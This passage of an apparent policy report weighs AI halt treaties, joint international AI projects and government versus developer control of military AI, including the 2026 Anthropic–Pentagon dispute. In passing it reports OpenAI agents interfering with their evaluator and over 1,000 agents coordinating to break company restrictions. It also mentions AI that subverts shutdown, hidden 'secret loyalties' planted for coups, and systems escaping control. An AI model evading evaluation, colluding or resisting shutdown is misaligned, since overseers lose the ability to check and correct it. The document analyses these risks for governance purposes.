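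Enforcement would be weakest against the two countries that matter most. If either suspects the other of hiding a site, it can request an inspection at short notice, but the council must approve it by consensus. While the council has only two members, each can block an inspection of its own territory, and probably a formal finding that it broke the rules. A refusal would look suspicious, but the accuser would have only its own spies to rely on and would have to either accept the risk or attack a nuclear power.

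### What a halt would mean for armies

The training limits apply to governments as well as companies, so armed forces could not secretly build a more advanced model without breaking the treaty. Their large data centres would also be monitored, but the treaty allows more automatic equipment and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may find this unfair. Monitoring would also be weakest at the sites most likely to host a secret project.

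The treaty does not ban the military use of existing AI. An army could still use a current model to plan strikes or find targets, and the treaty would not help a developer that objected. One early step suggested on the way to a full halt is a promise by the United States and China not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

A halt has mixed effects on the risk of government capture. Governments have less reason to seize a developer if it can't build anything much more powerful than what they can already buy. But the treaty would also give them a register of every large cluster and close supervision of the people who know how to use it. Scher et al. note that the US government might gather chips into monitored sites through its power to take private property for public use, with compensation. Their proposal doesn't require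 public ownership, but a government that later broke the treaty could take over the hardware much more easily.

### Has the moment for this treaty passed?

The treaty's limits reflect the AI of mid-2025. By the threefold trend, a model trained in late 2026 with 10²⁴ operations would be better than DeepSeek-V3, so negotiators would probably need to lower the limit to get the same protection, which they could do easily.

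A harder problem is that the treaty lets people keep running existing models. That was reasonable in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, inspectors would also have to control what people used it for, which is far more invasive than checking for large training runs. Amodei's account of progress in 2026 suggests that AI is beginning to reach that point. A halt that started now would need such controls or would have to rely on people not asking their models to do forbidden research.

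Although delay makes a halt harder to design, it may also increase support for one. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. In a version of their paper presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues offer the treaty as an example of how such a prohibition could work. They also suggest reaching the treaty in stages, starting with hotlines, joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs, none of which requires either country to give up much.

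### Lighter agreements

Wagman proposes a pact that would let development continue until agreed warning signs appear. These include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual growth in compute, and practices that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work before reaching it. The United States and China would only have to agree on a few disasters that both want to avoid, and could still disagree about privacy, censorship and military use.

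Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force's only means of coercion is its assessments. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. That gives governments a reason to comply even if they distrust one another. But the task force can be slow to respond to new kinds of crime, and a similar delay in AI could do much more harm. In an earlier column, Wagman (2026) wanted governments to begin by bringing together people who had built AI systems and people experienced in negotiating between distrustful parties, and to turn their shared fears into binding commitments.

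States would give up much less under a pact of this kind than under a halt if the danger turns out to be distant. But the pact works only if they recognise the warning signs in time. Scher and his co-authors think nobody can do that reliably, which is their main reason for stopping early. One of Wagman's warning signs may also have appeared already, since she describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Unless negotiators set the triggers above what has already happened, the pact might require a slowdown on the day it took effect.

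In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose something narrower, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. They argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors could not check a system without seeing a country's economic and military secrets. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. The cartel could reduce the risk that one country mistakes another's commercial data centre for a weapons project, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

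### A national ban as a first step

The United States could also begin with a domestic law. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

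The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem. The sponsors' summary from early September covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When the two lawmakers unveiled the bill later that month, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that exceeds human ability. Both versions also cover AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The difference matters because today's best models arguably match people at many tasks already. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

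The sponsors' publicity gives this objection some support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents working together to break the company's restrictions. Congress could fix this by using a compute limit like the one in MIRI's treaty or by defining the forbidden abilities more precisely.

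If the United States paused alone, it would have only about three months to persuade China to join before losing its lead. Supporters of a national pause can answer that a president could not carry out a treaty without a domestic law. Congress had to pass one in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. But a law that took effect only when China adopted a similar one would meet that need with less risk and still show Beijing that the offer was serious.

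Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could still veto the bill.

### Building advanced AI together

A shared project would let development continue without competition between member states. If one organisation builds the most advanced systems for many states, no member gains by cutting safety work to finish before another.

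The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023 by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, takes this idea furthest. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from trying. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The consortium would be highly secure and put safety first. The proposal does not address how to persuade states to accept such a ban. It would also need much of the same verification as a halt, since members would have to know that nobody was training a large model elsewhere.

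"CERN for AI" is a popular label for several different plans. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has argued for a version in which countries and companies would pool resources to build AI safely. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues instead suggested a joint project that would give safety researchers compute and access to advanced models. Such a project would be easier to set up, but developers would keep racing. CERN's practice of publishing its results is also a poor fit for building dangerous systems, because publishing a powerful model would give it to everyone.

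William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought prefer the example of Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. They think it is a closer parallel because AGI, like satellites, would have mainly commercial uses. The United States was well ahead in the technology but chose to share ownership. Its company, Comsat, began with about 61% of the shares, so the country kept most of its influence while its allies had less reason to build a competing system. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An Intelsat for AI would appeal to Washington more than MAGIC would, but if China also stayed out and set up a rival, the main race would continue between two blocs.

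In his 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories overseen by several governments. They would study how to make AI safe and develop defences in case someone else's system escaped control. Having several laboratories would avoid a single point of failure. Bengio's plan is the only one of the four designed for the possibility that somebody breaks the rules and succeeds.

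The designs differ on who would control the results. For CERN and Intelsat, the table gives the rules of the original organisations, but an AI project modelled on either could adopt different ones.

| Design | Who owns the models or results | Who votes | Who may use them | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium, for its members | Member states | Members share the benefits | No rival military projects, but the monopoly alone does not settle how members may use the consortium's models |
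| CERN | The organisation, which publishes its results | Each member state has one vote | Anyone | CERN may not do military work |
| Intelsat | Members, in proportion to their investment | Votes followed investment, with a limit of 40% for any member from 1973 | Any country that paid | No specialised military services, but armies could use ordinary lines |
| Bengio's network | The laboratories, under multilateral oversight | Participating governments share oversight | The laboratories, for safety research and defence | Defence against rogue AI, not national advantage |

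CERN could easily keep its ban on military work because armies had little use for its particles. Armies have many uses for a general-purpose model, so a member that could not get what it wanted from the shared project would be tempted to leave or build its own model.

### Objections to a halt

Critics say that a halt rewards cheats, because a small secret project that would fall behind in a race has no competition when everyone else has stopped. A state that secretly progressed at a tenth of the normal speed for five years would end up six months of normal progress ahead. The treaty is meant to make even slow progress difficult by monitoring chips and restricting research. Its drafters still admit that leaders may have to weigh the risk of somebody else's hidden project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and racing. A shared project is less vulnerable to cheating because it continues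 to advance, so a secret project would have to overtake it.

A halt would also deny people the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would remain available and that specialised medical AI could still improve. The size of the loss depends on what one expects from advanced AI. Suppose a halt removed a 10% chance that AI would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, saving about 820 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a halt of more than about 14 years would cause more deaths than it prevented. If it could prevent a tenth of them, the limit would be almost 140 years. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a longer halt, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The case against a halt lasting decades is therefore strong only for people who expect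 AI to prevent a large share of deaths and who care mostly about those alive today.

The possible need for force is a harder objection to answer. Scher and his co-authors argue that an explicit threat makes force less likely to be used, because everyone will know the consequences. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In both cases, much stronger countries attacked a state without nuclear weapons. These examples suggest that the United States and China together could stop a smaller country, but not that either could safely bomb the other. Under the treaty, members would agree not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, but a government whose data centres had just been bombed might not honour that commitment.

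Some people fear that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. The drafters agree that it could, but they think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or impossible, citizens would have accepted the surveillance for much less in return.

### Objections to a shared project

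A shared project might speed up development of the technology it was meant to control, because it would combine the best researchers, the most chips and the ideas that rivals now keep from one another. Supporters reply that a monopoly can go as slowly as its members like, but some members will be impatient for medicines or economic growth. Majority voting would allow a cautious minority to be overruled, while a veto for every member may prevent the project from ever agreeing on anything and lead the members most eager for progress to leave.

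Scher and colleagues object more fundamentally that nobody would learn how to align a superintelligence just by owning the project jointly. A careful international laboratory could make the same fatal mistake as a careless company. They include a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their halt, so their disagreement with supporters of a shared project is partly about timing. People who think safety research needs increasingly powerful models will want to start the project now, while those who expect the first serious failure to be irreversible will want the research done before anyone builds those models.

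The most common worry is concentration of power. A single project with a monopoly would have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. Supporters can reply that the alternative may be control by one company or government, which would be worse than control by many. That is true only if the members really share control. In an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the country with the most votes might get its way on nearly everything. Equal votes would give small states a large say over a technology they did little to build. Bengio's network spreads the risk across several laboratories, but each additional laboratory gives spies another place to steal a model.

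A single project would also be an obvious target for seizure. The police and army of the country hosting its laboratory would be much closer than anyone else's. If the host took over, it would immediately gain what every member had paid for. Some of the safeguards that Scher and his co-authors suggest against withdrawal from a halt could help. Members could put the chips in a third country, install switches that let any member shut the chips down permanently, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. None of these would stop the host from detaining the staff or copying a model before the others noticed.

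The project would also need staff, chips and models, most of which are now at private companies. If governments forced the companies to hand these over, that would be government capture by a group of states, even if the founding agreement banned military use.

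## Who should control advanced AI in war: governments or developers

A single government could take over a developer more easily than a group of states could, because the company is already subject to that government's laws. The government may not need to own the company to control it. The US government, for example, can pressure a developer through contracts, emergency powers, security rules and export licences, each with different legal limits.

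### How the US government can gain control

Buying AI is the mildest way for a government to gain control over its military use. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). A developer that accepts this term gives up its own limits on military use. Refusal has been affordable so far. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth at most $200 million each, and Anthropic raised about 400 times that when it went public. Companies such as Amazon and Google, which also sell cloud services to the government, have more to lose.

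The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president compel companies to deal with the government. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. What it would let him demand is uncertain:

| Demand | Government's argument | Developer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Faster access to the same model | The president can put defence orders first, a power in regular use | Weak |
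| The same model without the contract's limits on use | The product is unchanged, and the president can set conditions on services he allocates | The limits are part of the service, and no other customer can buy the model without them |
| A model retrained without its safeguards | The Act covers the development of critical technology | This is a new product, which the Act does not clearly cover, and forced retraining may violate freedom of speech |

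Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government on the contract limits, but he expects courts to resist forced retraining more. In a partly similar case under another law, a judge refused to let the FBI make Apple unlock an iPhone. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* says no government has ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to force it to provide a product it considers unsafe.

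The government could still get its way without winning in court. Disobeying an order is a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and sue at once. Many developers would prefer to settle first.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes another limit. The president has to find that a material is scarce and essential, and that the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That condition is easier to meet for steel than for software, because a company can copy software for the army without taking it from anyone else, though the compute to run it is scarce. In April, a House committee voted 41-0 for a bill that would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so this requirement would restrain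 them less than it seems.

Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for a stopgap funding law, would extend them from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The stopgap became law in September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final text kept the December date, the powers will lapse within days unless Congress acts. A long lapse is unlikely, because Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

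Two statutes also let the Pentagon exclude a developer as a supply chain risk. It used both to designate Anthropic a risk in March 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

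Excluding a developer does not give the state its technology. Exclusion can lead to capture only if the developer cannot survive the loss of business, and Anthropic still held a record share sale two months after the ruling. A wider ban could hurt much more. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* notes that the company disputes the Pentagon's power to stop contractors from using Claude in non-defence work.

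Secrecy rules give the government control more slowly. Outside nuclear weapons research, it can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it cannot simply declare a company's work secret. But a developer that accepts classified work needs clearances for its staff and buildings. The government can withdraw those clearances, and judges have rarely questioned its decisions to do so since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Clearances would also change who could work on the models. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions came from China and 37% from the United States.

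Export law can restrict private research directly, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export. If the government controlled advanced models in this way, a developer might need licences for some of its own staff. The Biden administration issued controls on the parameters of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped them before companies had to comply. The government can also use licences to bargain. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to sell the chips there. Officials could similarly ask a developer for military access to its models in return for a licence.

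Outright nationalisation would be the hardest route. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep a strike from interrupting military supplies, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. Congress could restore it, but the Constitution would still require fair compensation. Compensation for Anthropic, at its value after its first day of trading, would be roughly a quarter of annual federal spending.

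A partial stake is much cheaper than full ownership. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, without a seat on the board. Such deals have become common enough that a Senate panel wants an oversight board and regular briefings on the Pentagon's investments, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

### How the Chinese government can gain control

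Chinese companies have broader duties to the state. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The 2015 National Security Law imposes similar duties towards the police, the security agencies and the armed forces. A 2010 law allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation for national defence.

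These laws contain limits, such as requiring intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School argues in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* that foreign critics put too much weight on the wording. A Chinese company that wanted to refuse a request would have no independent court to protect it, regardless of the text.

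The Chinese state also has influence inside companies. Many large private firms have Communist Party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained a seat on its board.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Much of it works through ordinary purchasing. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a Georgetown University report by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examines Chinese military AI contracts from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were newer kinds of supplier that reported no state ownership.

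The Chinese army can therefore buy a good deal of AI, as the American army does. But no leading Chinese developer has publicly fought its government over military use, and one that objected privately would have good reason to keep quiet. American officials can argue that when a US developer turns down the Pentagon, it imposes unilateral caution on the whole country.

### The forecast of a government project

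In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and that he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for much of the computing power. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, under an arrangement like the Pentagon's with a contractor such as Boeing, and did not expect literal nationalisation. Even so, a developer would struggle to withdraw its technology once its best researchers and models were inside a secure government site.

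Tomasik quotes a similar prediction by Sam Altman, who wrote that governments that got serious about superhuman AI would be "likely to out-resource any private company". The claim about money is now the weakest part of this case. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for all its work under the Defense Production Act, including munitions, minerals and chemicals. Anthropic's share sale alone raised more than two and a half times as much. The developers do not need Washington's money, although Washington could spend more than that.

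In 2024 the USCC recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, using long-term contracts with leading companies and the highest priority for their supplies. Congress has not created one. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan asked for less, telling the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies that would give the military priority access to compute in a national emergency. So far, policy is closer to the plan than to Aschenbrenner's forecast, though his deadline has not passed.

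### The case for state control

Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but not the head of an AI company. If a developer can forbid a lawful operation, a private contract overrides the decision of elected leaders. An army also needs to know that its tools will work. In the ruling that Huamani reported, the majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military tasks the contract allowed. Unlike a company that sells artillery shells, an AI developer can change how its product behaves after delivery by updating it.

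This is a strong argument for democratic control, but a demand from one department is a weak form of it. Rozenshtein argues that the dispute arose because Congress had set no substantive rules for military AI. If Congress has never taken a position on a use, a developer that refuses it is not clearly overruling the voters.

Protecting advanced AI from theft is another reason to involve the state. RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights", which set out a five-level scale for AI security, argues that companies would need help from the national security community to withstand the most capable foreign spies. But governments can give that help without taking control, and they can also fail to keep secrets, as they did when Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the design of the atomic bomb.

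Private control could also be dangerous. The head of the first company to build superintelligence might have more power than any president, restrained only by a board of directors. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, treats company leaders as possible coup plotters, alongside heads of state and military officers. Keeping the army out would therefore not remove the risk of a takeover.

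### The case against it

The same report explains why a single government project might be worse. People who seize power have always needed many others to go along with them, and soldiers or officials who refuse can stop a coup. Advanced AI could do their work instead. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which this could help a small group:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally.
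- Insiders could build in secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

The more people a plot needs, the less likely it is that all of them will comply. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of refusing, regardless of what the others do. The chance that everyone complies is about 51% if the plot needs three people and 11% if it needs ten. Real people influence one another, so one refusal in a large group may also lead to more.

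Supporters of state control can reply that governments have courts, legislatures and officers sworn to uphold the constitution. But these checks were designed for human subordinates, and they would work for AI only if someone built the systems to refuse unlawful orders. A military may well be reluctant to own weapons that can refuse its orders.

Secrecy would weaken checks on the technology. In a classified project, outside evaluators would need clearances and could publish little. Employees who noticed a danger could tell an inspector general or a congressional committee, but usually not the public or a researcher at another laboratory who might know how to fix it. Companies already keep some of their safety research secret, so the loss would be smaller than if they published all of it.

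Rivals would also find a military project more alarming than a commercial one. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. A company's new model could cause the same fear, but a secret military laboratory is harder to interpret as anything other than a threat.

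In a 2024 essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar find it unclear whether merging Western AGI projects into one would reduce racing overall. American developers would no longer race one another, and a larger lead over China might leave more time for safety, but China might respond by starting its own project or trying harder to steal the results. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively oppose a single project, mostly because it would concentrate power.

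The arguments for and against state control conflict less than they appear to. Most of the arguments for it support a government's authority over its own armed forces and government help with security, while most of those against it concern a secret project with a monopoly. A government can decide how its army uses AI without owning the only developer. It is harder to settle what should happen when a developer refuses a lawful use. If several companies offer comparable models, the army can buy from another one, and the refusal does little harm to democratic government. If only one company has the capability, it can effectively veto the government's decision, and the pressure to seize the company will be much greater.

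### Would cooperation prevent capture or invite it?

Tomasik argued that hostility between states makes them more likely to use AI for war or totalitarian control. If so, reducing that hostility would give them less reason to take over their AI developers. American history offers some support for this. The Defense Production Act's powers to requisition property and control wages and prices lapsed in 1953, the year the Korean War ended. But Congress kept the power to compel companies to accept contracts, which has outlasted the war by more than 70 years.

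The argument assumes that states want control of AI mainly because of their rivals. But states also want AI to watch their own citizens and to fight weaker countries, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove neither motive. The agreement would also have to calm the officials who would order a military takeover of AI, and it might alarm them instead if it left each government suspecting the other of cheating.

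Others fear that cooperation among developers would itself give the government a role. American developers may need protection from antitrust law to slow down together. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could provide that protection and is one of the most readily available options. Section 4558, which covers these agreements, never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). But the agreement must serve national defence, and a federal official must chair the meetings that draft it.

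Inspections would also give the state much of the information it needs to run a developer itself, as would the register of chips and experts under MIRI's treaty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's proposed cartel would make companies depend on the state in another way. A company that relied on government contracts and on state help with the cartel's rules would find it harder to refuse a later military request.

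Letting the government inspect a company does not usually lead to the government running it. Supervisors have worked inside large American banks for decades without running them. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a counterexample. In July 2008, Congress created a stronger regulator with the power to take control of them if they got into trouble, and the regulator did so less than six weeks later. Inspection made the takeover easier, but the regulator could act because Congress had given it that power. A law on AI inspections could withhold that power from inspectors and place them in a civilian agency or an independent organisation.

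Foreign inspectors might protect developers from a military takeover, because an army that moved into a laboratory or diverted its chips would have trouble hiding this from people looking for unauthorised work. This would be especially useful in China. The authorities there can already demand most of the information an inspection would provide, so inspections would add little to their power over developers and might make their use of it more visible.

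While an agreement lasts, the government's weaker motive to capture developers probably matters more than its better knowledge of them, because a US government determined to control a developer already has many tools. The worst case is an agreement that sets up thorough inspections and then collapses. The government would then have an urgent reason to race and an up-to-date account of every important chip and researcher. Developers who fear capture should therefore care what happens to inspection records and inspectors' powers if an agreement ends.

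### Limits that stop short of either extreme

Congress could set rules that bind the military no matter who builds its AI. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with some such rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The military would have to record how systems selected targets, and log failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

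The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its draft would allow AI to help select nuclear targets, and it was less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. Such a law would reduce the harm a government could do with a captured model but would not make capture harder. To do that, Congress would have to narrow the Defense Production Act or bar the government from using it to remove safeguards. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put robust limits in the final defence bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

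Developers can also write limits into contracts without waiting for Congress. But a company cannot easily see how the military uses its model on a classified network, so it may never learn of a violation. The military, for its part, worries that a model contains restrictions it does not know about. A contract could address both problems by requiring the developer to disclose every built-in restriction and give notice before changing one, and by having an independent inspector with a security clearance check how the military uses the model. The two sides would still have to agree on which uses to forbid, and the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" leaves little room for that.

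Shared control would spread authority within the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules against any one person directing the most powerful systems, and independent audits for hidden loyalties. They want the military to buy from several developers, and they want AI that refuses to help with a coup. They would also give legislatures and courts access to strong AI, so that these are not far less capable than the executive they check. Commanders may object that extra approvals could make them lose a battle against an enemy that doesn't require them. This is a reasonable concern for a missile defence system that must respond in seconds, but much less so for decisions about who may retrain a model or change whom it obeys, which can usually wait for a second person's approval.

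## What happened when developers refused military uses

Before 2026, the best-known case of an AI developer turning down military work was Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, because analysts could not watch it all. Google supplied software for the project, but most of its employees heard about the contract only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter urging Google to stay out of the business of war, and roughly a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

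Google's refusal kept its own software out of Maven, but the project continued. Palantir, which builds data-analysis systems for armies and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work. In 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's contract had reportedly been worth at least $9 million. The Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers choose targets, which is closer to what the protesters feared than the original labelling of footage. Google's refusal may have delayed this development, but probably not by much, since other companies were willing to do the work.

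### How company rules loosened

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national security work, such as protecting software from hackers, fitted its mission. By December it was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive justified the new principles by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. Google therefore abandoned a rule it had adopted because of its staff, partly because of the race. The staff had also lost some of their power. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

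### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. It was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The fullest account of Anthropic's later quarrel with the Pentagon is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputes. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

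In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can legally buy a good deal of personal data, and AI could combine it into profiles of millions of people.

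The Pentagon argued that the law and military commanders, not the supplier, should decide how to use a weapon or an intelligence tool. It also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the dispute was more about who could forbid these uses than about what the military would do.

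The Pentagon's best evidence is its technology chief Emil Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. An officer facing incoming missiles would not have time to do that. Michael's other complaint, that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation, is weaker. It rested on an unnamed executive's remark to a contractor, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

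Anthropic's limits were written terms that the company had no technical means to enforce. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or switch off a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms on a classified network, Anthropic might never have found out.

### Threats and penalties

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

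Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

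The ban on contractors was potentially the most expensive penalty. Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, but the company gave an appeals court evidence that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The two sides still kept negotiating, and on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close".

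### What the courts decided

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it challenged the designations in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for a review |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the first designation | |
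| April 8 | | Three judges refuse to suspend the second designation |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| September 25 | | The judges uphold the second designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The official justification was a four-page memo by Michael, and the government had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also thought officials were not acting as if they really feared sabotage, because the government was still negotiating and was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

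Her findings are relevant to the worry that an AI company can change a product after the military has come to depend on it. A Claude model does not change after Anthropic delivers it. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. Tests could miss a hidden behaviour in a Claude model, as they could in any other developer's model.

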